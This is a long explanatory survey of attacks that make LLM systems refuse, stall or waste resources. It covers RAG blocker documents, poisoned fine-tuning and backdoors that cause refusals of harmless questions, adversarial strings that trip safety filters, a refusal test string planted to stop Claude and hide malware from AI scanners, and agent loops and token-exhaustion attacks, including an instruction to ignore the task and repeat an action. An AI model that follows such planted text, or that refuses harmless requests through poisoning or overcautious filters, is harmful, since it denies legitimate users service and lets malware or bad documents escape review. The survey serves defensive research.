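The instruction jammed more questions than the optimised document in every row, although it takes no computing to prepare. Shafran and colleagues describe their optimised documents as better than instructions on MS MARCO, and averaged over all three kinds of refusal, they did jam more questions, about 47% compared with 43%. But the other two kinds lower the instruction's average, because the models produced them less readily when instructed. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering can ask for the kind that works best. Across both retrievers on MS MARCO, instructions to claim a lack of information jammed 58% of questions on average, while optimised documents jammed 48%.

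Optimisation has a different advantage in that it doesn't rely on the model obeying commands in documents, which developers increasingly train models not to do. The passages written by GPT-4 Turbo mostly contained no commands either, but they worked less often, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes refused to write them. When Claude 3 Opus wrote them, the success rate fell by about half, partly because Claude tended to write accurate descriptions that helped the system answer.

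A blocker could also work just by pushing a useful document out of the top five. Shafran and colleagues tested this by retrieving four documents instead of five, with no blocker. At most 10% of the questions that Llama 2 7B had answered then went unanswered, and none did with Vicuna 7B. A planted document containing only the question jammed up to 20% of questions on Llama 2 7B, compared with 63% for an optimised one, so most of the jamming comes from the text in the second part.

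Planting more blocker documents weakened the attack. With three independently optimised documents, its success rate on Llama 2 7B fell from 66% to 46%, perhaps because the documents steered the model toward different responses.

Optimised documents also transferred poorly. A document built for one of the six models jammed another at most 19% of the time. On eight larger or commercial models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest rate was 13%. Some of these successes may be accidental, since a document containing only the question jammed up to 10% of questions on Mistral. Optimising documents directly against three commercial models worked better in a very small test, jamming three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

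### Jamming every question that contains a word

A blocking document built for one wording often fails when a user phrases the question differently. When Shafran and colleagues rephrased the target questions, the optimised documents jammed at most 16% of them. The hotel's owner would rather block any question that mentions the hotel, but the document can't open with a copy of every such question. Instead, its vector must be close to those of all questions containing the hotel's name and far from those of other questions.

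Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, built such a document. They took n ordinary questions, made a second version of each with the chosen word added, and searched for text that minimises

L = (1/n) × Σ [s(d, qᵢ) − s(d, qᵢ + w)]

where s is the similarity score, d is the planted document, qᵢ is a question and w is the word. The loss falls when the document moves towards the questions with the word or away from those without it. Simply repeating the word doesn't achieve this. Documents made that way never reached the top five, because the retriever responds to the meaning of the whole text.

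The search replaces one token at a time and uses the retriever's gradients to predict which replacement will lower L most. The attacker therefore needs the retriever's weights, which are public for many systems. To cause refusals, the rest of the document needed only an ordinary instruction to decline, so the attacker didn't need the language model's weights.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested three brand names on MS MARCO, with 25 real questions for each and three runs. They reported how often the models refused with and without the attack, but didn't exclude questions that the models refused even without it. The table averages their results over the three brands. The last column estimates the smallest possible jamming rate by assuming that every question refused before the attack stayed refused.

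| Model | Refused without attack | Refused with attack | Jamming rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 51% | 91% | 81% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21% | 95% | 94% |
| Gemma 7B | 55% | 77% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12% | 83% | 81% |

The attack clearly worked on these models, but the raw refusal rates sometimes overstate its effect. For one brand on Gemma 7B, refusals rose only from 57% to 67%. The attack was less effective on commercial models. Under attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 51% to 68% of the questions and GPT-4 refused only 11% to 25%, but there are no figures for how often they refused without it.

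*Phantom*'s conclusion also mentions a refusal attack on ChatRTX, NVIDIA's application for searching a user's own files. The ChatRTX experiments that Chaudhari and colleagues describe covered biased opinions and leaked documents, not refusals. They show that a product can retrieve a document optimised on Contriever even when the attacker doesn't know which retriever the product uses.

In *BadRAG*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) targeted whole subjects, such as a political party, through a group of related words. They first optimised a separate passage for each word, then grouped passages with similar vectors and merged each group into one. With ten merged passages, at least one appeared at the top of the results for 98% of the targeted questions on NQ, compared with 30% for ten passages made without merging.

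The planted passages claim that the retrieved material is private, which triggers the model's own safeguards for personal data. When these passages were in the database, GPT-4 refused 72% to 75% of targeted questions, Llama 2 83% to 87%, and Claude 3 Opus at least 98%. Refusal rates were below 0.3% without the passages. A plain instruction to ignore the documents made GPT-4 refuse only 2.4% of the time, so the claim of privacy accounts for most of the effect.

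BadRAG achieved its high rates in an easier test than the one for blocker documents. It used ten planted passages, which can fill most or all of the places for retrieved passages in the prompt, and Shafran and colleagues found the same approach completely ineffective with one document. The database may also have been small. Xue and colleagues state that the ten passages made up 0.04% of it, which implies about 25,000 passages, although NQ has 2.6 million.

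How well both word-based attacks work depends heavily on the retriever. On NQ, BadRAG's passages reached the top of the results for 98% of targeted questions with Contriever, 62% with a retriever called ANCE and 14% with one called DPR, even though the attacker had access to each retriever's weights. Phantom documents built for Contriever never reached the top five on DPR or ANCE. Copying the question avoids this problem, since any good retriever will match a question with itself. Attackers therefore have to choose between a document that works with many retrievers and one that works with many wordings.

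### Larger databases and later attacks

Database size seems to matter less than how many genuine documents the model reads alongside the planted one. In experiments by Shafran and colleagues, the blocker was the top result for 82% of questions on NQ but 50% on MS MARCO, which is more than three times as large. It still almost always ranked in the top five, which is high enough for the model to read it.

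Genuine documents in the prompt can be a bigger obstacle. When Shafran and colleagues raised the number of retrieved documents from three to ten, the jamming rate fell from 72% to 26% on Vicuna 7B, though only from 60% to 51% on Llama 2 7B. More genuine documents probably give the model more evidence against the planted text. If so, it would be easier for a small hotel's owner to block answers about the hotel than for someone to suppress a well-known fact, which more documents would cover.

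The teams that devised BadRAG and Phantom produced the results for them, and both teams had access to the retriever's weights in their main tests. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, noted that research on poisoning RAG systems still lacked a thorough assessment of the practical threat.

Later designs try to remove the limits of the early ones. *UniC-RAG* (2025) covers many questions by grouping them by meaning and optimising one planted text for each group. This is a compromise between copying a single question and covering every question that contains a certain word. The method corrupts RAG answers in general and isn't specific to jamming.

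*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) addresses the poor transfer of attacks between models. Its attacker plants one document per question and can't inspect the retriever, the language model or the retrieved documents. The idea is that many models have learned to refuse similar things, so a text that triggers one model's safety training may also trigger another's. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) also exploits safety filters and, like Shafran and colleagues, discards questions that the system couldn't answer before the attack.

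An attacker may not need to make the model refuse openly. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes "soft failures", in which the model writes a fluent, coherent response that contains no useful information. The method generates candidate documents, has a language model score how useful the resulting answers are, and evolves the documents that make the answers least useful while still being retrieved. A guest who asked about noise might read that experiences vary and that comfort depends on the room, and would have no reason to suspect that the system had retrieved three complaints about the street.

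## How can planted text make a model refuse harmless requests?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and an attacker can exploit this safety feature to block harmless requests from legitimate users. A blocker document planted in a database makes a model refuse one chosen question when it answers from that database. Poisoned training data can make a model refuse harmless questions in general, and a short planted string can make a safety filter block nearly everything a user sends.

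Either the model or a separate filter can refuse a request. The model refuses by writing an apology, as it would any other answer, because its post-training included examples of apologies. The filter, often a smaller language model, reads the conversation and labels it safe or unsafe. If it is labeled unsafe, the service withholds or cuts off the answer, even if the model could have given a good one. An attacker can therefore block a harmless request by fooling either one.

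### Training a model to refuse

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) describes AutoPoison, an attack that turns ordinary fine-tuning examples into refusals. The attacker takes a harmless question from a public dataset, adds an instruction to explain why it can't be answered, and sends both to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacker then removes the added instruction and pairs the original question with the model's refusal. Each poisoned example is a real question with a fluent, relevant reply, so it contains no odd strings for a reviewer to notice.

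Shu and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 10% of a dataset of 52,000 examples. They used it to fine-tune three sizes of OPT, an open model from 2022, and tested them on about 15,000 questions written by people. The poisoned models generated new excuses for refusing questions they had not seen in training. Asked which US state is the largest, one generated the reply that it had no access to real-time information. The middle-sized model, with 1.3 billion parameters, learned to refuse fastest. The attack needs no trigger, so every user of the model is exposed to it.

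Shu and colleagues counted only "informative" refusals, which give a reason. This makes their comparison of AutoPoison with a simpler attack unfair, because the simpler attack used the same stock apology in every poisoned example, and that apology gives hardly any reason. A model that answered every question with it would have scored close to zero, despite being useless to its users. AutoPoison scored much higher than the simpler attack, but the simpler attack may well have caused some refusals that weren't counted. With 10% poison, it lowered the measured relevance of the 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers from 0.67 to 0.59, while AutoPoison lowered it only to 0.65.

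The evidence that the poisoning is hard to notice is also weaker than it looks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.4% both before and after poisoning. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model's score had little room to fall. A stronger model might have shown some damage. The poisoned examples were also easier to spot when judged on helpfulness instead of fluency. GPT-4 gave normal answers an average of 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and the refusals 4.4.

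In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024; figures from the April 2025 revision) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train models on ten examples of harmless requests answered with refusals. GPT-3.5 then refused 57% of harmless test requests, but GPT-4o refused only 2%. They then added a backdoor using 20 examples, in which requests containing a trigger were refused and requests without it were answered normally. The trigger was a polite sentence that could appear in anyone's prompt template. When it was present, GPT-3.5 refused 78% of requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

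The paper's introduction attributes the 78% to "ChatGPT", which hides the much lower figure for the newer model. Zhang, Xiong and Mao also don't report how often the backdoored models refused without the trigger, so we can't tell how well the backdoor stayed hidden. They suggest that GPT-4o resisted because it reasons better. That is possible, but GPT-4o doesn't generate reasoning tokens before it answers, and OpenAI may have trained it harder against needless refusals.

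*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a narrower attack, in which poisoned alignment data makes a model refuse harmless questions on a chosen topic or from a chosen group of people, such as gamers. It also covers federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model by exchanging updates instead of data. A malicious participant can change the training objective as well as the examples, much as a model publisher can. Refusing one group discriminates against its members as well as denying them service. It is also harder to detect than refusing everybody, because a general test may contain few questions that concern the group.

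### Making a filter block safe requests

Most research on filters concerns jailbreaks that get past them. Zhang, Xiong and Mao studied the opposite error, in which the filter blocks a harmless request. Their attacker doesn't write the user's question but can add text to the template that the user's software wraps around every question. Let m be a question, t the normal template and t′ the altered one, and let f be 1 if the filter blocks the request and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker wants

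f(m + t) = 0 and f(m + t′) = 1

for every harmless question m, where the plus sign means joining the texts.

The search for the added text starts from an openly harmful request, which the filter already blocks. In each round, the attacker replaces or deletes pieces of it and keeps the version with the lowest

loss = (average loss on the label "unsafe") + 0.0001 × length² + 0.1 × similarity

where length is the number of characters and similarity measures how close the text still is in meaning to the harmful request it came from. The length term matters a good deal. A string of 179 characters, about what an earlier search method produced, has a penalty of 3.2, and one of 40 characters has a penalty of only 0.16. After some dozens of rounds, what remains is a short run of mostly meaningless fragments that still makes the filter respond as if the request were harmful.

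The attacker needs the filter's weights to guide this search efficiently. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama Guard series of filter models. An attacker who sees only the service's responses can swap and delete words at random and keep the changes that trigger more refusals. The table shows the share of harmless requests that the text blocked at each position in the request.

| Target | What the attacker can see | Text at the end | Text at the start | Text at a random place | Average length in characters |
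|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Weights | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% | 34 to 40 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Responses only | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Responses only | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% | 11 to 18 |
| GPT-4o | Responses only | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 16 to 21 |

The rows for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o measure refusals by the models themselves, so the attack looks most dangerous against a separate filter. Text built for Llama Guard 3 also made the closely related Llama Guard 2 block 66% of requests, but made GPT-4o refuse only 0.7%. A service's filter could therefore block its users' requests even if the planted text doesn't affect the model behind it.

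A person who inspected the template might notice the fragments, since some were alarming words. When Zhang, Xiong and Mao banned a list of such words, the planted text grew to 49 characters and still made Llama Guard 3 block 97.6% of requests. The planted text worked better on short questions than on long ones, probably because a long question contains more harmless text to offset it.

The hard part for an attacker is getting the text into the template. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest exploiting a bug in the user's software, offering a poisoned template for download, or controlling a file that an agent adds to its prompts. They built an example on AnythingLLM, a tool for making language-model applications, and almost every request failed. Public records listed 46 vulnerabilities in the tool. An attacker who can rewrite files on someone's computer has many other ways to cause trouble, but this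 attack makes the failure look like the result of an overcautious safety system, so the victim may blame the provider. An attacker could much more easily put the text in a file or web page that the system already reads, as happened in the best-documented case, which involved Claude.

### A test string that stopped Claude

Anthropic published a string that outsiders could use to trigger a refusal. From the Claude 4 models onwards, its service could stop an answer midway if a filter detected a policy breach. The application then received a stop code marking the refusal but no message to show the user, so its developers had to handle that case themselves. By 12 September 2025, Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* included a string that always caused such a refusal, so that developers could test their code without writing something harmful.

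In February 2026 other people began putting the string on their own websites. *of agents and refusals* (2026), a personal web page dated 13 February that included the string, says it had circulated a couple of days earlier. The blogger Aphyr, tired of spam written by language models, put it on every page of his site. When he then asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat paused with a notice that safety filters had flagged it.

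In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only when the page marked it up as computer code, not when it appeared in an ordinary paragraph. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching it again, so Aphyr expected the string to take some days to work everywhere.

An attacker could break someone's application with the same text a site owner would plant to keep Claude out. The security researcher Nick Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, showed that Claude stopped when it read a file containing the string. He pointed out that an attacker could also put it in a support ticket, a wiki page in a RAG database, the output of a tool or a chat that several people share. Unlike the filter attack on Llama Guard, this required no search, access to weights or guesswork about which text would work.

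Frichette called this a risk in how applications use Claude, not a vulnerability in Claude itself. But Anthropic chose to make the string work inside the prompt, where untrusted text also ends up. A test signal sent outside the prompt would have served developers just as well without letting strangers trigger refusals.

Anthropic later disabled the string. A copy of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* from 13 May 2026 no longer contains it, and Frichette reports that it no longer had any effect as of May. An incident report from early March still described the string as working, so the change came between then and May.

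### Why one refusal can become many

The string could do lasting damage because of the way chat applications remember things. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the application resends the earlier conversation each time:

1. Somebody plants the string in a message or a document, and the application adds it to the conversation.
2. The filter stops the answer.
3. The user asks something else, and the application sends the new question together with the old text.
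4. The filter reads the string again and stops that answer too.

The refusals continue until someone removes the planted text or starts a new conversation. From the start, Anthropic warned developers in its documentation to reset the conversation after a refusal, because further attempts would otherwise fail too. The warning is still there because any text that triggers a filter, not just the test string, can cause the same problem if it stays in the history.

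*The Refusal String Attack*, a post of 9 March 2026 on the blog of an AI agent that runs on Claude, reports that someone posted the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, with a comment about testing a "killswitch". Each time the agent's scheduled job fetched the page, the session ended without an error message. The logs showed breaches of usage policy, which made it look as if the agent had done something wrong. Its operator first removed the Wikipedia task, but sessions kept ending, probably because the stored context from earlier runs still contained the string. Finding the cause took twelve hours.

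The post is a single account, apparently written by the agent itself, and nobody seems to have confirmed it independently, but its main points fit Anthropic's documentation. The current edition of *Handle streaming refusals*, whose examples use Claude Opus 5.5 from September 2026, explains that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so an operator who watches only the error rate will miss it. The service now also reports the policy area behind each refusal, which should shorten that sort of search.

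### When no answer counts as a pass

A refusal does more harm if a program treats it as a successful result. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated audit in which a model reads a document and decides which checks to run. If the document contains the test string, the model stops before any check begins, and the record can look like a normal completion. Someone could therefore put the string in a bad document to avoid scrutiny.

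Malware writers appear to have tried something similar without the test string. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes malicious code that opens with a comment full of text likely to breach a model's safety policy. The computer skips the comment when it runs the program, but a model that analyses the file reads it first and may refuse to go on. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* points out that a filter can cut the model off before it identifies the malware, even if the model is able to do so. If the scanner then treats the lack of an answer as a clean result, the malware gets through. Conventional scanners that search for known patterns or watch what a program does still work, so the trick mainly threatens services that rely on a language model alone.

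### A more sensitive filter is easier to trip

A filter that catches more harmful requests usually also blocks more harmless ones, and it gives an attacker an easier target. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can get worse. Suppose that a filter gives each request a danger score and blocks those above a threshold. Harmless requests average −4, with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker's text adds 3 to any score. (The scores follow a normal distribution.)

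| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked with the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 16% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 84% |

An operator who lowered the threshold would see false alarms rise to 2.3% and might accept that for the sake of safety. But the lower threshold would also allow the attack to cause an outage rather than a minor disruption, and no test on normal traffic would reveal this.

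Real filters err on the side of caution when the stakes are high. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users complained that it refused harmless questions. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had warned that it had set the safeguards conservatively and that they would trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. No attacker was involved in these false alarms, and they don't show how easily planted text could have caused more.

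Showing users a model's safeguards also involves a trade-off. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards, then reversed the decision and apologised. It explained, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that visible safeguards have to be more robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause few false alarms. An attacker who wants to cause refusals can also probe visible safeguards, as the search against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did by counting refusals. But hiding refusals leaves honest users unable to tell why an answer is poor, and operators unable to spot an attack.

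Attempts to make existing filters harder to trigger with planted text have left them nearly useless. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried two jailbreak defences, one that randomly alters the request and one that adds protective text to it. At best, these lowered the success rate of their attack to about 40%. With the defences in place, the filters caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack.

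It may be easier to limit the harm from false alarms. Anthropic now sends some flagged requests to another of its models instead of returning a refusal, and advises developers to do the same. A user whose harmless question triggers the filter then gets an answer, though often from a less capable model. This works well for accidental false alarms, but planted text goes to the second model along with the question, so an attacker may be able to find a string that triggers the filters on both.

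## How can poisoning stall an agent that uses tools?

Planted text can make an agent hang, repeat itself or take hundreds of unnecessary steps. An agent works in a loop:

1. The model reads the task and everything else in its context, then writes either a tool call or a final answer.
2. If it writes a tool call, the software around it runs the tool, which might be a program, a web search or a click on a page.
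3. The software adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again to choose its next action.

The agent's loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the software stops the loop. An attacker can prolong the loop with a command that never finishes, so the model never gets another turn, or with an action that the model repeats without making progress. The attacker can also make the agent use far more tool calls than the task requires before it reaches the right answer.

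### Training an agent to hang

Gao and colleagues extended P-DoS from chat models to three kinds of agent. For an agent that writes and runs Python, they paired requests containing a trigger with programs that loop forever. For an agent that runs operating-system commands, the poisoned response was a command to wait 99,999 seconds, or almost 28 hours. For a shopping agent, they placed a fake product with a broken purchase button on a shopping site and trained the agent to choose it after the trigger. The agent then tried to buy the product over and over.

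| Agent | Models | Poisoned share | Success with trigger | Clean score before and after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Llama 2 7B | 1% | 100% | 19.2%, 19.1% |
| Code | Llama 2 13B | 1% | 100% | 21.6%, 21.3% |
| Operating system | AgentLM 7B | 20% | 90% | 66.8%, 64.5% |
| Operating system | AgentLM 13B | 20% | 100% | 68.4%, 68.7% |
| Shopping | AgentLM 7B | 20% | 97.2% | 97.6%, 95.6% |
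| Shopping | AgentLM 13B | 20% | 100% | 97.8%, 96.3% |

The clean score for code agents is the share of HumanEval programming problems they solved on the first attempt. For the other agents, it is how often they performed the correct operation. No agent took the planted action without the trigger.

The success rate measures how often the agent took the planted action, not how long it stayed stuck or what that cost. An ordinary timeout would end both the endless program and the 28-hour wait. Until then, the model writes nothing, so the stall mostly ties up the machine that runs the tool. A timeout on each command wouldn't help the shopping agent, because each click finishes quickly. Each new attempt also uses the model again. But for that attack, the attacker also needs a product page on the site where the agent shops.

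Gao and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training method, but they trained these agents with the ordinary loss, so someone who only contributes data could try the same attack. Supplying 20% of somebody else's dataset would be difficult, but they took that figure from an earlier study of agent backdoors, and the attack may need less. Llama 2 and AgentLM both date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how easily a current agent would learn the same behaviour.

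### Telling an agent to repeat itself

An attacker can also try to start a loop by putting an instruction in the agent's context. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) ended a user's request with an instruction to ignore the task and repeat the last action 100 times. They ran 144 test cases in an emulator, where a second language model generated the tools' responses. Failures rose from 15.3% to 59.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2. Paraphrasing the request or swapping characters in it instead had almost no effect on the failure rate, and adding optimised gibberish had little.

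These figures rely on the agents' own judgement of whether they had finished, which Zhang and colleagues checked only on a random sample. A bigger limitation is that the malicious instruction was in the user's own request, so an attacker who wants to disrupt somebody else's agent has to deliver the instruction another way.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on two working agents, one that managed a Gmail account and one that analysed spreadsheet files. When the instruction was in the user's request, the loop attack succeeded 90% of the time on the email agent and 85% on the spreadsheet agent. It succeeded only 20% of the time when the instruction was in an incoming email, and never when it was in a spreadsheet. Leaving an earlier attack in the agent's memory had no effect. An emailed instruction to perform a specific wrong action worked more often than the emailed loop attack, succeeding 60%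 of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that an email agent is more sensitive to written commands because its job is to understand messages and act on them.

Simply telling an agent to repeat an action was a weak form of context poisoning even in 2024. Most later attacks instead give the agent a plausible reason to keep working.

### Messages that spread between agents

In a multi-agent system, agents divide up a task and send each other messages, so one stalled agent can affect the rest. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, designed a message that makes an agent send it back to itself, which keeps the agent blocked, and to the agents connected to it, which spreads the problem. They describe the system as a graph in which lines connect agents that can communicate, and they count an agent as blocked if it keeps producing the blocking response from some point onwards. In theory, the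 message eventually blocks every agent it can reach.

Zhou and colleagues tested this in AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks for building such systems. They compared it with a simpler instruction to repeat the last action 100 times and ask other agents to do the same. The table shows the average share of agents blocked over ten trials, in groups of ten agents that could all see each other's messages.

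| Model | AutoGen, CORBA | AutoGen, simpler instruction | Camel, CORBA | Camel, simpler instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 52% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 41% | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 44% | 54% | 53% |

Across groups of three, five and ten agents, CORBA blocked more agents than the simpler instruction in 14 of 24 comparisons, fewer in 8 and the same number in 2. It did worse in every group that used GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper's claim that CORBA outperforms the simpler instruction therefore isn't true throughout.

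CORBA's advantage is clearer when agents can message only certain others. In chains, rings, trees, stars and random networks, it blocked 57% to 98% of agents, while the simpler instruction blocked 32% to 82%. CORBA did better in every case. In star networks, where all messages pass through one hub, it blocked 92% to 98% of agents and peaked after about four turns.

These results count blocked agents and don't measure wasted tokens or money. The researchers gave the message directly to a randomly chosen agent. A real attacker would have to get it to the first agent from outside, and the 20% success rate for emailed loops in *Breaking Agents* suggests this could be the hard part.

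### Why a cap on each response isn't enough

An output cap limits one response, but an agent may produce hundreds of responses during a single task. If the cap is M tokens and the agent calls the model n times, total output can reach n × M. The input can grow faster still, because the model rereads the accumulated context at every step. If the context starts at c tokens and grows by a tokens per step, the total input over n calls is

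nc + a × n(n − 1)/2

Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions. At each step the model writes a 300-token tool call and gets back a 700-token result, so the context grows by 1,000 tokens.

| Model calls | Total output | Total input |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 tokens | 95,000 tokens |
| 100 | 30,000 tokens | 5,450,000 tokens |

Ten times as many calls produce ten times as much output but require about 57 times as much input. Every response is 300 tokens long, so even a strict cap of 1,000 tokens per response would never take effect. Many providers charge less for text the model has recently processed, which reduces the bill but doesn't remove the problem.

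### Tools that withhold their results

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. An MCP server provides a tool and a written description that the model reads, so whoever runs the server can influence the agent. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists "denial of wallet" through crafted chains of tool calls.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, built by changing a server's text and its rules for returning results. With each call, the agent has to supply a step number and a long list of numbers written out in full, which serves only to make the model write. If the list is correct, the server reports progress and requests the next step. If the agent abbreviates the list, the server requests it again. It returns the real result only after the last step. A search algorithm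 improved the server's wording by trying small edits and building on the ones that worked.

The researchers tested six open models on 464 requests, each of which needed one tool. On one of the two test sets, the attack raised Llama 3.3 70B's average output from 260 tokens to 81,830, about five times the 16,384-token cap on each response. The attack apparently used about six tool calls, so an average call would have stayed below the cap.

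The headline 658-fold increase comes from Mistral Large, whose output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. The ratio is high partly because the normal output was short, but the smallest increase for any model was still about 65-fold.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attack "maintains task correctness", but the results vary by model. Llama 3.3 finished the task after the full detour 96.2% of the time, close to its normal success rate of 98.1%. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek's outputs did so 76.3% of the time, compared with its normal rate of 95.4%. Some of that gap may come from runs in which the agent completed the task without following the detour, since the attack counted as successful only if the agent did both.

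These experiments measured the attack's effect on other work, which the P-DoS tests on chat models did not. On a server with eight high-end graphics processors, the attack roughly halved the speed of a harmless workload running alongside it. In one case, the speed fell from 4,001 to 1,417 tokens per second.

Zhou and colleagues used a simulated agent. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar design on OpenClaw, a real agent that users extend with "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts). They put the step-by-step procedure in a malicious skill and ran it on commercial models with real billing: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Median input rose by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4, depending on the model and the attack's settings.

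That is far less than 658, although the two studies can't be compared directly because one counted output and the other input. A real agent also uses many tokens on normal requests. OpenClaw includes the instructions for every enabled skill in every model call. Some agents reduced their token use further by writing a short script to generate the list of numbers. Dong and colleagues responded by requiring a different number at one position in each step, which stops an agent from reusing an old list, but they acknowledge that a capable agent could write a script to handle this too. Their range is probably a better guide than the simulated results for estimating a bill, though it comes from a single type of agent.

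### A truthful tool that never reports completion

The malicious servers in *Beyond Max Tokens* use a made-up, pointless procedure, which a careful reviewer might notice. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a tool that does nothing deceptive. The attacker is a customer of a business software service that charges a subscription and pays for its agent's model use. The customer submits a tool that checks whether a background process has finished, then asks the agent to confirm completion before ending a task.

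In one example, the agent has to create a channel for a team and post a message. The added tool reports whether the company's staff directory has finished synchronising. If other people keep updating the directory, the tool correctly reports that work is pending. The agent then keeps checking long after it has created the channel. Tool calls rose from 5 to 200 in all three repetitions, and the agent still passed the checks on the original task.

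The fortyfold increase depends on the 200-step limit that Yu and colleagues set. The largest increase they report, almost 94-fold, is in requests to other software, not in tokens. They also selected tasks and tool-prompt combinations that produced large increases, so these figures don't describe a typical task.

The comparisons isolate the cause. In the directory example, the agent stopped normally when it had only the tool or only the added request. It also stopped when it had both but the directory had no more updates. However, the experiments simulated the pending updates, and on a real service the attack would last only as long as the background process stayed unfinished. The attacker also has to send the request, so the attack relies partly on a resource-intensive prompt and gives the provider an account to investigate.

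### Puzzles in a coding agent's files

Planted text can lengthen an agent's reasoning as well as its chain of tool calls. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by planting text that first induces a chosen tool call and then adds material that prolongs the reasoning. It reports that shopping, email and operating-system agents used up to ten times as many reasoning tokens, while their accuracy stayed close to normal.

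Kumar and colleagues tested OverThink's decoy problems on coding agents. They hid the problems in skill files, in README files (which introduce a software project) and in the code itself. To give the agent a reason to solve a problem, they made some small detail of the finished program, such as a colour or shape, depend on the answer. They used 90 poisoned samples, 30 for each type of file, and all the resulting programs passed their tests. Skill files had the largest effect:

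| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens, before and after | Increase | Output tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 to 795 | 4.3 times | 2,657 to 9,929 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 to 622 | 2.8 times | 2,495 to 10,545 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 to 9,175 | 12.7 times | 182 to 389 |

The paper's abstract gives a maximum increase of 17 times, but its results and conclusion give 12.7.

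Decoys in README files and code added fewer tokens to Claude Code's work than to that of the other agents, which partly supports Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that it resists the attack better than they do. But with skill files, its output grew by about 8,000 tokens, almost as much as OpenCode's reasoning did. Codex and Claude Code wrote extra files to work out the decoy problems, so much of the waste appeared in their output. An operator who monitored only reasoning tokens would have missed most of it.

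## How likely are these attacks outside the laboratory?

Context poisoning has already interrupted deployed systems, though only briefly and on a small scale. The clearest case is the test string that made Claude refuse, which some site owners put on their pages in early 2026. As of October 2026, however, nobody has publicly confirmed that poisoned training data made a deployed language model unavailable or noticeably worse.

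Most of the experiments start with the poison already in the dataset or the model. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a very large literature makes this assumption, and they asked how an attacker would get the poison there.

### Timing an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot

Many developers train on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Editors and bots usually remove vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time seldom reaches a training set. But developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes regularly, since it doesn't allow them to crawl the live site.

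In an attack that Carlini and colleagues called frontrunning, a malicious edit only has to be on the page when the copying program reaches that article. The snapshot keeps the edit even if an editor later removes it from the live site.

The copying times were easy to predict. In 2022, Wikipedia began a snapshot of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copied the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day, at about the same speed each time. An article copied nine hours into one snapshot would be copied about nine hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues worked out earlier copying times by checking which edits the snapshot included. Most of their predictions for the next snapshot were right to within about 30 minutes, on top of a similar uncertainty about the earlier times.

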